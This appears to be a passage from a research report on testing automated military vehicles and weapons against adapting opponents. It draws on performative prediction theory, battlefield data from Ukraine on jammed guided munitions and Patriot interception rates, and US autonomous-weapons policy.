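Machine learning normally assumes that new cases will resemble the training cases. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when people know how software judges them and can change themselves to get a better result. In its model, a player called Jury designs a rule for classifying people, and a player called Contestant may then change their own attributes, at a cost. Jury tries to give Contestant the label that was correct before the change.

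Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of 600 or more. A loan is worth 50 to each applicant, and inflating a score costs 1 per point, so everyone between 550 and 600 will inflate their score to 600. The bank can restore its old standard by raising the bar to 650, which only people who started at 600 or above will find worth reaching. Good borrowers who started below 650 then have to inflate their scores too.

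The bank can make this correction because it knows what it costs applicants to inflate a score and what they gain by it. Hardt and colleagues also assume that Contestant weighs a cost, and their efficient algorithms work for certain kinds of cost function. An army seldom knows what it costs its opponent to adapt, and that cost can drop overnight when the opponent gets new equipment.

Perdomo and colleagues generalised the idea in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which treats strategic classification as a special case. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once a model with settings θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases it brings about:

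PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A developer would naturally deploy the model, collect the new data, retrain, and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its deployment leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a road by repeating the last delay it measured. The delay is 20 minutes when drivers see no forecast, and each minute of forecast delay drives away enough traffic to cut the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a delay of 10, a forecast of 10 produces 15, and a forecast of 15 produces 12.5. The forecasts settle near 13.3 minutes, where they match the real delay. If each forecast minute instead cuts the delay by a minute and a half, a forecast of 20 eliminates the delay, the next forecast of 0 brings it back to 20, and the app keeps alternating between the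 two.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model under certain conditions, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also sets out. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means it curves like a bowl with a single lowest point. The sensitivity ε, which measures how far the distribution moves for a given change in the model, must also be less than γ/β. Here γ measures how strongly the bowl curves, and β measures how abruptly its slope can change. If the app minimises squared error, γ/β is 1. The sensitivity is 0.5 in the first version of the example, which settles, and 1.5 in the second, which does not. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle.

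War most clearly violates the limit on sensitivity, which requires small changes in the system to cause only small changes in behaviour. Opponents can switch from one method to another. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who oversees American spending on the war in Ukraine, reported that Russia was increasingly using drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier proofs rely on limited sensitivity, and retraining can quickly become unstable when behaviour changes abruptly.

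The basic theory also treats D as fixed, so that the same model always produces the same behaviour. But an opponent remembers and re-equips, so an army that went back to last year's software would not see the enemy return to last year's behaviour. The theory also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have, whether in war or on ordinary roads.

A stable result may still be bad. Perdomo and colleagues stress that stability does not imply the lowest performative risk. In the merge game, the outcome where the truck always waits is stable because neither side gains by changing, but it is still a bad outcome.

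### Guided shells under jamming

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to its target with the help of GPS. In early 2014 the US Army tested a version called Increment 1b in Arizona. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), rated it effective. The median shell landed 2 metres from the target, and the shells met the 10-metre requirement with or without GPS jamming.

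Figures from Ukraine are much worse, but they come from leaked documents. In May 2024 the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) described confidential Ukrainian assessments in which more than half of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than 10% did some months later. According to the assessments, Russian jamming caused the drop. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, reported that the data covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, and that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. If the rate fell by the same percentage each month, it halved about every 2.2 months.

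The size of the fall is uncertain for several reasons. The Ukrainian assessment noted that troops fired far fewer shells later in the period and did not see where many of them landed. A Times reporter saw only one of the two reports and heard the other described, according to the Times article in The Japan Times (2024). Kyiv Post suggested that crews may have worked from poor target coordinates or skipped steps in the demanding firing procedure, and complained that nobody had defined a hit. Guided shells from other countries, including some that do not use GPS, also became less accurate, and Kyiv Post could not establish why.

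The published costs do not quite fit the hit rates either. In the worst case, one shell in 19 hit its target and each successful strike cost $1.9 million, which implies about $100,000 per shell. At that price, the January figure of $300,000 per strike implies that one shell in three succeeded, well below 55%. Perhaps a "successful strike" required more than a hit. It is still believable that the shells became less effective, since Ukrainian troops stopped using them and the United States stopped supplying them.

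Neither newspaper account identifies the version that Ukraine fired, so the comparison with the Arizona test is loose. If Ukraine fired the version tested in 2014, even a test that included jamming did not predict the effect of jamming nine years later.

The Ukrainian assessments also show how long an update lasted for JDAMs, kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones. Russia was unprepared for JDAMs in February 2023, but their success rate dropped within weeks. In May the manufacturer delivered guidance that resisted jamming better. Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, about two months after the update. JDAMs still hit their targets more than 60% of the time for much of the year.

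### Patriot interceptions

Ukraine relies on Patriot, an American air-defence system, to intercept ballistic missiles. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for these missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*). The newspaper attributed the fall to probable Russian modifications that make missiles dive steeply or manoeuvre near the end of their flight. According to Firstpost, it used Ukrainian Air Force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience.

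Yurii Ihnat, the Air Force's spokesman, said Patriot engages ballistic missiles automatically and has to calculate where its interceptor will meet them, which is harder when a missile changes course. He had described the same problem that May, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. The US Special Inspector General, citing the Defense Intelligence Agency, also attributed Ukraine's difficulty intercepting these missiles to recent Russian improvements. The Inspector General's two examples were that Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June 2025 and stopped seven of 13 on 9 July.

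Other data weaken the case for a sudden collapse in September, however. *Iskander*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, uses strike data compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk. In those data, Ukraine intercepted about 16% of the missiles in the months before June 2025, 37% from June to September, and 18% in the first 24 days of October. The summer rate was the exception, and the rate then fell back towards its earlier level. The RUSI and Financial Times figures are also hard to reconcile. If the rate climbed to 37% by August and then fell to 6%, the average for June to September should be below 37%, unless the two counts cover different missiles.

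Average interception rates also obscure large differences between attacks. Between June and September, Ukraine intercepted no ballistic missiles in 36 of 50 attacks, and 52 of its 67 interceptions came in six engagements. A few large attacks can therefore change a monthly rate substantially.

RUSI considers steeper flight paths and better decoys plausible causes of the fall in Ukraine's interception rate, and doubts that larger salvos explain it. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* suggests that Russia may have aimed more often at places without Patriots. It also suggests that Ukraine, short of interceptors, may be firing one at each missile instead of two or three. If a single interceptor succeeds 60% of the time and each shot is independent, at least one of two succeeds 84% of the time, so the shortage could lower the rate from 84% to 60% without any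 change in the missile. The newsletter acknowledges that the shortage began before the reported drop. Ukraine does not publish how many interceptions it attempts, so outsiders cannot separate these causes.

The 2026 figures point more strongly to interceptor supply. Radio Svoboda's *Міноборони* reported the Defence Ministry's claim that Ukraine shot down 40% of ballistic missiles in June. In one overnight attack on 5–6 July, Ukraine stopped none of 29 fast missiles. A Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times' *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show* found that higher interception rates broadly coincided with announced interceptor deliveries. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* covers the autumn.

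| Period | Stopped | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 20 of 128 (16%) | Independent count, from RUSI |
| June–September 2025 | 67 of 179 (37%) | Independent count, from RUSI |
| September 2025 | 6% | Air Force data compiled by an outside group |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 14 of 78 (18%) | Independent count, from RUSI |
| June 2026 | 40% | Official, from Radio Svoboda |
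| 5–6 July 2026 | 0 of 29 | Official, from The Straits Times |
| September to late November 2026 | 26 of about 331 (8%) | Interceptions official, launches estimated, from The New Voice of Ukraine |

President Zelenskyy said in autumn 2026 that Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot missiles a month. If it had no reserves, it had about 33 interceptors for the 83 days in the last row of the table. Even if every one had hit, Ukraine would have stopped only 10% of the missiles. The 8% interception rate therefore mostly reflects how many interceptors Ukraine had. Evidence of adaptation is better for 2025, when officials on both sides of the Atlantic described the same change in how the missiles flew.

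### How fast each side adapts

Published estimates of how long an adaptation cycle lasts are expert opinion. In 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the New York Times that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing, and that a new weapon is most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. The JDAM's history is roughly consistent with his estimates. Ukrainian officials were less pessimistic and told the Post in 2024 that weapons then working well would probably become much less effective within a year.

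Reports from 2026 give interception rates, from which the pace of adaptation can only be inferred. Ukraine's interception rate for drones fell from 87% in September 2025 to 80% in October, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. It cited a report that Russia had improved the timing of its attacks by tracking where Ukrainian air defences were and how long they took to reload. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that the rate for all air targets recovered from 80.2% in December to 90% in March, which the Defence Ministry credits to new and improved systems. In April Ukraine stopped 89% of drones, according to official figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Efficiency of Ukrainian air defense in April exceeds 88%* (2026).

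Ukraine's performance declined and then recovered within about half a year, while the volume and mix of attacks also changed. The recovery shows that an old test result can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

### When the validation report arrives late

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system's effectiveness halves every three months as the opponent adapts, and that validation takes twelve months. By the time the validation report is finished, the system's effectiveness will have halved four times, to about 6% of what was measured at the start.

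| Time since the measurement | Measured effect remaining |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 90% |
| 3 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 6% |

The wartime figures do not follow as smooth a curve as the illustration. The illustration also assumes that the opponent adapts throughout validation, which is realistic if an earlier version is already in service or the vehicle shares software with a commercial model. An opponent who has never met the system cannot respond to it directly, which helped the first JDAMs. But secrecy only postpones the decline. If the halving began on the first day of use, the system would average about a third of its tested effect over its first year.

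### Testing again, and faster

Sofia and colleagues recommend that armies test continuously and update quickly. They describe the obstacle as a "lifecycle paradox", in which armies buy hardware over decades but have to change its software within days or hours. European acquisition cycles have typically taken 10 to 20 years. The European Union's AGILE fund, set up to be fast, aims to get technology to armed forces within one to three years. On Patt's estimate, a radio would need reprogramming or replacing at least four times in that period.

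An update is useful even if it fixes no known flaw. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, recommend that armies use several different models and regularly modify or rebuild them, so that an opponent who obtains one model cannot rely on it in battle. They thought training took too long for rapid updates. Sofia and colleagues now estimate that updating an AI model takes hours, so checking the new version has become the slower step.

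Each update to a vehicle weakens the evidence from tests of the previous version. By the rule of three, it takes 10,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. An army that updated its trucks every two weeks would need more than 700 failure-free trials a day to show this for each version. Simulation can supply that many trials, but the simulated opponent may already be out of date.

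Incremental certification would reduce the work by re-examining only what an update changes. It is not yet an established method for defence, where Sofia and colleagues expect developers to demonstrate it between 2027 and 2029. It suits software made of separate parts with clear boundaries. Retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the new threat, as it did with the wind-farm controllers, so an assessor could not safely skip any part of the re-examination.

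Developers could keep the software that protects civilians stable, test it thoroughly, and update only the parts that deal with an opponent. Each update would then need less retesting, as long as the vehicle can tell which situation it is in. If an opponent passes for a civilian, the vehicle would respond with the software that changes slowly.

Monitoring in the field can show when a test result no longer holds, but it yields less information as the system fails. Ukrainian crews fired fewer Excalibur shells as the hit rate fell, which left less data about the worst period. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that soldiers fighting for their lives will try a weapon three times and then throw it aside. A weapon with a 50% success rate has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row, so some units would abandon it although it still worked half the time,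 and the developer would learn little from their decision.

Fixes also depend on how quickly reports of failures reach someone who can act on them. Ukrainian officials told the Post that bureaucracy had delayed changes to failing weapons. An American defence official replied that solutions had sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

### Performance that rests on physics

An opponent cannot easily take away performance that depends on physics. A follower that leaves 65.4 metres at 20 m/s can stop in time even if the vehicle ahead halts instantly, and that will still be true in ten years. In January 2024 Ukraine's command asked its supporters for M26 rockets, which have no guidance to jam and scatter small bombs over a wide area to make up for poor accuracy.

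Physics can also limit how much accuracy a guided weapon loses when an opponent interferes with it. A JDAM that loses GPS falls back on its own motion sensors, and the US Air Force expects half of such bombs to land within 30 metres of the target, provided the aircraft gives them an accurate starting position. In Ukraine, some JDAMs missed by up to three-quarters of a mile, so this limit did not always hold. Even when it does, the remaining accuracy may be too low for the job. One Ukrainian official said that a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water if it is 10 metres off.

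The GBU-39, a small guided bomb, hit its target nearly 90% of the time despite jamming. The Ukrainian assessments attributed this partly to the bomb's small surface area. But Ukraine had used the bomb for at most five months when the assessments ended, and a ground-launched version did badly.

Ballistic missiles also give attackers a physical advantage because they leave defenders minutes or even seconds to respond (Associated Press, *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses*, 2026). This has been true throughout the war. According to the data RUSI used, Ukraine intercepted 24% of the 939 Iskander and Kinzhal missiles fired between September 2022 and late October 2025.

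The most durable test results for an automated truck are those about the truck itself. Its developers can measure its braking distance on a track and, apart from wear, expect the figure to hold for years. Their estimate of the top speed of the enemy's drones holds only until the enemy fields a faster one.

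## Can an armed opponent's behaviour be learned from data?

Developers of automated road vehicles use recordings to estimate how other people will behave. Most people on a public road make no effort to hide how they drive, so a company can film as many of them as it can afford to.

### What road developers have

Several companies and universities publish driving recordings for training and testing software. Most were made by sensors on a test vehicle and show the movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians on a detailed map. The table lists four of the best-known sets.

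| Dataset | Publisher | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Waymo | 103,000 scenes of 20 seconds (about 570 hours) | City and suburban streets in the United States |
| nuPlan | Motional, a robotaxi developer | About 1,300 hours | Human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore |
| Argoverse 2, motion forecasting part | Argo AI, a developer that has since closed | 250,000 scenes of 11 seconds (about 760 hours) | Streets in six American cities |
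| highD | RWTH Aachen University | 16.5 hours, about 110,000 vehicles | Drone video of German motorways |

The Waymo figures come from *MotionLM* (2023). According to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Waymo searched its recordings for moments when road users affect one another, so the dataset has a higher proportion of contested turns and merges than ordinary driving.

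The crash reports that companies must file with the American road-safety regulator cover events that these recordings seldom contain. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) cites an analysis that used these reports to sort robotaxi crashes in San Francisco into four general types, one of which was missed detections. Cummings wants weapons developers to learn from such failures. They could learn about their own software this way, but not about an enemy's machines, because the enemy does not file crash reports.

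### Scoring a simulated driver

Developers train programs on these recordings to play the other road users in simulation. The programs have to react to the automated vehicle, because a car that only replays its recorded path can drive into the vehicle if the vehicle does something new. Waymo runs a public contest for these programs, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The paper of the same name (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so a program that always imitates the most typical driver would score badly.

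Each program is given one second of a recorded scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, as *UniMM* (2025) describes. The score uses those versions to estimate how likely the real road users' behaviour was. In simplified form, if a real car was doing about 30 km/h at one moment, and the same car was doing so in 8 of the 32 versions, the program scores 0.25 for that car's speed.

The 2025 contest combined ten measurements of this kind, which *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarises. Four concern each road user's own motion, such as speed and acceleration. Three concern interactions with other road users, including collisions and time to collision. The last three concern the road, including a red-light measurement that the organisers added that year. The organisers revise the metrics annually, so scores from different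 years are not comparable.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that SMART-R1, the program the 2025 paper introduces, scored 0.7855 on the 2025 test. A baseline in which everybody keeps a constant velocity scored 0.3985. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because drivers act differently in the same situation and the recording contains only one of the possible outcomes.

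This scoring method would not work for an armed opponent. Drivers in the recordings almost never collide, so a simulated driver who chased and rammed the automated vehicle would count as unrealistic. Eight seconds is also very short compared with the days people may spend preparing an ambush. Finally, the score requires recordings of real opponents, which an army mostly lacks.

### What an opponent keeps out of the record

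In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data their developers used. War makes each of these qualities hard to achieve. He concludes that such systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about his report, gives an ordinary example of the problem. In a 2020 video, an executive at a military sensor company demonstrated software that could tell military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the software marked a person in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

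Holland Michel writes mainly about what a machine senses while operating. His argument applies at least as strongly to the data an army collects about an opponent beforehand, which has five separate gaps.

Most of what an army records about a potential enemy comes from exercises and patrols. Crews in peacetime follow safety rules, save fuel and avoid provoking anyone, but in war they accept risks they would not take in training.

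Armed forces hold back some capabilities until they need them. The American term is "wartime reserve modes", which are ways of operating a sensor, radio or weapon that work best if the enemy has never seen them. In the Second World War, the British had strips of foil that confused radar, but held them back for more than a year in case Germany copied the idea. German engineers had invented the same thing and kept it secret for the same reason. The British first used the strips over Hamburg in July 1943 and lost 12 of 791 bombers, a much lower rate than on earlier raids. Records of those earlier raids, however long, would not have shown the strips.

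Outsiders can watch how a drone moves but cannot read the code that controls it. An army's own secrecy makes this worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) lists classification barriers, corrupted data and spoofing among the reasons that adequate data are often unavailable. The paper is about governments trying to foresee an attack, but engineers who lack clearance to see their own intelligence service's data face a similar barrier.

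If an opponent uses a manoeuvre in 1 in 20 encounters, an army with records of 30 encounters has a 21% chance of never having seen it. With 300 encounters, the chance is practically zero.

An armed opponent can stage the behaviour that the other side records. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with dummy equipment and fake radio traffic, to make Germany expect an attack at Calais. German intelligence collected plenty of data on this army, but intercepting more of the fake radio traffic would have made its error worse.

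The first, second and last gaps are the most serious because collecting more data does not close them. Rare behaviour is missing from road recordings by chance, so a longer recording will eventually include it, but an opponent deliberately withholds the behaviour that matters most.

Holland Michel's conclusion is a little too strong, however. In a statement that UNIDIR (2021) published with the report, he calls autonomous systems unique among weapons because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Some of these failures are foreseeable, since a developer who knows that an opponent holds back capabilities can at least test what happens when a drone flies faster than any on record. Developers of automated road vehicles also expect failures they have not thought of, which is why they monitor vehicles after release.

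Lindsay's argument that AI needs good data and clear judgment, which war seldom supplies, goes back to his work with the economist Avi Goldfarb in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). An earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorts military tasks by these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
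| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

A supply truck on a guarded road has a clear goal and ample data to learn from. Once somebody starts ambushing it, the goal stays just as clear, but data about the ambushers are sparse. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect a shrewd adversary to change any problem that AI has learned to predict well. Even if the truck's developers had gathered enough data, such a change would leave them short of relevant data again.

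### One drone, three rules

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has 40 recordings of an enemy drone losing its radio link. Each time, the drone turned round and flew home. An engineer wants to know what it will do next time, and thinks of three rules that its software might follow:

1. It always flies home when it loses the link.
2. It flies home unless it has already picked out a target, in which case it carries on and attacks.
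3. It flies home until its commanders switch on a mode reserved for a major offensive. After that, it circles and waits for the link to return.

If none of the 40 drones had picked out a target and the offensive had not begun, all three rules predict the same 40 flights. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one makes the evidence more likely than the other. Here each rule gives the recordings a probability of 1. An engineer who thought the first rule four times as likely as the second before watching the recordings should still think so afterwards. Another 4,000 recordings of the same kind would not change the odds.

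The aircraft flew home after all forty recorded signal losses. By the rule of three, the chance of any other response is below about 7%, at 95% confidence, but only for signal losses like the recorded ones.

If a truck's designers rely on the first rule but the second is true, the truck may treat a drone that has lost its link as harmless, keep driving in the open, and be hit.

A recording of a drone losing its link after it had picked out a target would distinguish the first rule from the second. Whether the army gets such a recording depends partly on the opponent, who can keep these drones away from places where others are watching. No recording made before the offensive could distinguish the first rule from the third.

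Real recordings are harder to interpret than these. Video shows a drone turning back but not why. A low battery or an order from its operator would look the same. If a person is flying the drone, there may be no fixed rule to find.

Developers of automated road vehicles seldom know the rule behind a driver's actions either. A recording does not show whether a driver slowed down out of politeness or because the phone rang. This matters little when estimating an average crash rate, but an armed opponent can choose the situation in which the three rules differ.

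The 40 recordings do show some of what the machine can do. If one drone flew home at 25 m/s, drones of that type can fly at least that fast. More recordings can raise that figure but not lower it, as with the braking limits that Certad and colleagues took from their campus video.

### Threat models and captured equipment

An army that cannot record an opponent in enough situations has to use other sources, and each gives different information about the opponent's hardware, tactics and decision logic.

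| Source | Hardware | Tactics | Decision logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Estimated | Inferred from doctrine and exercises | Analysts' judgment |
| Captured equipment | Measured directly | Little, unless the crew or documents come with it | Testable for the software on board |
| Self-play | Engineers have to supply it | Tactics that work in the simulator | The program's own, not the enemy's |
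| Battlefield recordings | Appearance, and minimum performance | Whatever the enemy did in view of a camera | Guesses from past actions |

A threat model is a description or simulation of an opponent's equipment and behaviour, built largely from intelligence such as photographs, intercepted signals, test launches, published doctrine and reports from people inside the other army. Its advantage is that it can include things nobody has recorded. An analyst who knows the size of a drone's battery can estimate the drone's range without waiting to observe a long flight, and can write all three rules above into a simulation.

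An error in a threat model affects every test that uses it. In the early 1970s Western analysts saw the Soviet MiG-25, a jet with very large wings that had set speed records, and feared that it was an agile fighter. In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected by flying one to Japan. Engineers took the aircraft apart and found that it was heavy, built largely of steel, and designed to intercept bombers at high speed. A Western pilot who had trained against the earlier estimate would have prepared for the wrong kind of aircraft.

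The engineers could measure the MiG-25 directly, but much of what the Americans learned about Soviet training and daily life in the squadrons came from questioning Belenko. The Soviet Union then changed the aircraft's radar and other systems because it had to assume its enemies knew the old ones.

A captured modern machine may also contain the software that makes its decisions. This is the only substitute that lets engineers experiment on the opponent's actual decision logic. They could take a captured drone to a range, cut its link after it had picked out a target, and see whether the second rule was true. The researchers who beat KataGo could likewise run a copy of it on any position they liked.

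Even so, a captured drone might behave the same way under the first and third rules, because an army can wait to load a wartime mode until it wants to use it. The drone may also erase its memory or carry an older version of the software. If people make the important decisions from a control room, the drone itself makes few of them. Engineers should therefore record which version they tested and which behaviour they could not trigger.

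### Self-play

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. It needs no data about an opponent, so it is attractive when the opponent is secretive, but experiments on driving show that it has limitations.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared three kinds of simulated driver on Waymo's realism score. Drivers trained by self-play alone scored 0.68 and were least realistic in their speed, acceleration and distance from the nearest object. Adding a little human data raised the score to 0.725, and further data made almost no difference. A driver trained on 52 days of human driving scored highest, at 0.755, but crashed more and completed fewer tasks than the self-play drivers.

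Self-play thus produced programs that drove competently but not quite like people. This is a defect on the road because traffic depends on conventions. The road version of the merge game has two stable outcomes, and copies of one program might settle on the one human drivers do not use. With a small amount of human data, the program can learn which convention people follow.

The hostile version of that game has no convention to learn, because when one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, a given side gets the same result in every stable outcome. A program that plays perfectly is guaranteed at least that result, whatever the opponent does. In this respect self-play suits an armed opponent better than it suits traffic, since a defender with such a program would not need to know which of the three rules the drone was following.

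The guarantee holds only if the program plays nearly perfectly, which is hard to achieve. KataGo did not manage it even in a board game. It trained against copies of itself that had the same weakness against ring-shaped groups of stones, so none of them learned to exploit it.

The simulator also has to describe the opponent's abilities and aims correctly. Suppose a truck drives at 15 m/s with a drone 300 metres behind it, and the nearest cover is 600 metres ahead. The truck needs 40 seconds to get there. If the simulated drone flies at 20 m/s, it takes 60 seconds to catch up, and the program learns to run for cover. If the real drone flies at 30 m/s, it catches the truck after 20 seconds, halfway to cover. More self-play will not reveal the mistake, because every simulated game uses the same wrong speed.

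The opponent's aims are just as uncertain. A program trained against opponents who want to destroy the truck may be unprepared for one who wants to capture it, or to film it running over a bystander. Self-play can still find tactics that no analyst has thought of, which an army could add to its threat model, but it cannot show how likely the enemy is to use them.

### What Ukraine has opened

When Goldfarb and Lindsay published their argument, few armies had much data from a large modern war, but Ukraine now has a great deal. In January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine would build a system on which allies could train their software. He described the country's combat data as one of its "cards" in negotiations, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*.

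Ukraine runs at least two such systems. One is the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment built on software from the American company Palantir, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported the Dataroom's opening. By 11 June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026), which adds that public releases do not specify the data rights or commercial terms.

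The other is Avengers AI Labs, which the Defence Ministry runs. In March Fedorov announced that Ukraine would open battlefield data to allies through a platform that protects sensitive material (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers under an agreement it signed with Ukraine on 24 August (Antoniuk 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

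In late September the British Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects using Ukrainian data. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the companies will work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect its soldiers. Each company must also pass Ukrainian export-control checks before it gets access, and cannot view the dataset directly (LB.ua, *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs*, 2026).

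The collection contains more than 5 million frames with labelled objects. Most come from drones, through DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. According to the British Ministry of Defence's statement *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, the images come from daylight and thermal cameras, and the database also has sensor data from over 6 million detections of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft such as Shahed attack drones.

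The results so far come from the Ukrainian ministry that runs the platform. LB.ua reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies are training models on it and that three products built with it are in use at the front, but does not name the products. The ministry also says systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

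The 70% figure is impressive if it is right, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how the ministry counted the targets. Suppose a set of videos contains 100 enemy vehicles and human analysts have found 80. Software that finds 70% of those 80 has found 56 of the 100. The 20 that the analysts missed are the best hidden, and developers cannot label a vehicle that nobody has noticed. This is a milder form of the problem with wartime modes, since the enemy's most successful concealment is the least likely to appear in the training data.

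Even a perfect score would measure only recognition. The labels identify an object as a tank or a Shahed, and a model trained on them learns what enemy hardware looks like in daylight and in infrared. An automated truck could use such a model directly, for example to detect a drone overhead. Published descriptions mention military objects but not civilians, although they give only examples. A truck that has to tell a fighter from a villager would need many labelled images of both.

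Some of the footage must also contain tactics, such as how far apart vehicles drive and when they move. Developers could extract these by tracking objects from frame to frame, much as road engineers do, if the delay and the anonymising leave enough information about time and place. The patterns would describe Russian forces as Ukrainian drones filmed them between 2022 and 2026. Another army might drive differently, and Russian crews may well behave differently when they think nobody is filming.

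The footage contains little direct evidence of decision logic, and old footage could mislead if the opponent has changed its software. The British competition is for software that keeps drones working when they lose contact with their operators or with satellite navigation, and Russia has the same reason to want such software. Once Russian drones use it, older recordings of drones flying home, however many there are, would describe a rule they no longer follow.

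The ban on downloads also makes a safety case harder to assess. An assessor would need to see the training data to check whether it included staged scenes or only one season's weather, and even the companies cannot see it. Ukraine has good reasons for the ban, since its soldiers' lives may depend on it. A British developer could report how its model performed on the platform, but the assessor would have to trust the Ukrainian ministry's description of the data behind the result.

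## How do armed forces test against systems they cannot obtain, and which road methods help?

An army has to decide whether its own machines are ready even when it cannot obtain its opponent's to test against. The United States publishes its rule for autonomous weapons, so outsiders can compare it with road-vehicle standards.

### The American rule

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, and less independent ones such as homing missiles. Developers must test these weapons realistically enough to give "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

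Road standards have no equivalent of the word "adaptive". The directive's phrase "realistic and practicable" serves roughly the same purpose as "reasonably foreseeable", which is to spare developers from preparing for everything imaginable. But IEEE's definition of "reasonably foreseeable" requires a credible or measurable rate of occurrence, which engineers can estimate from recordings. A countermeasure can be practicable even if nobody has ever used it, so testers have to judge what the opponent could do. The directive also gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but does not specify any.

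The directive defines failure more broadly than the road standards do. The car industry covers accidents and attacks in separate standards, and neither covers someone who boxes a vehicle in with two trucks. The directive lists software errors alongside jamming, decoys and other enemy actions as causes of failure, so a developer cannot discount a failure because the enemy caused it. It adds that reducing failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety accepts some risk for a similar reason.

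The directive applies only to weapons, however, and excludes unarmed platforms, even self-driving ones. An automated supply truck would therefore be exempt from the American rule that most clearly requires testing against an adaptive opponent, although the ordinary rules for buying and testing military equipment would still apply. The directive would cover the truck if the army mounted a gun on it that chose its own targets.

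Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The department's deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, which is likely to be common in a war. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attack are exempt from the review but still have to pass testing.

The directive requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and to check that later software changes have not damaged critical safety features. A modified weapon needs a new review if its developers expect countermeasures substantially different from those in the earlier approval. The directive is less clear about whether an unmodified weapon needs one when its opponent has changed methods. In that case the army depends on monitoring to detect the change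 and prompt more tests.

### An overdue update

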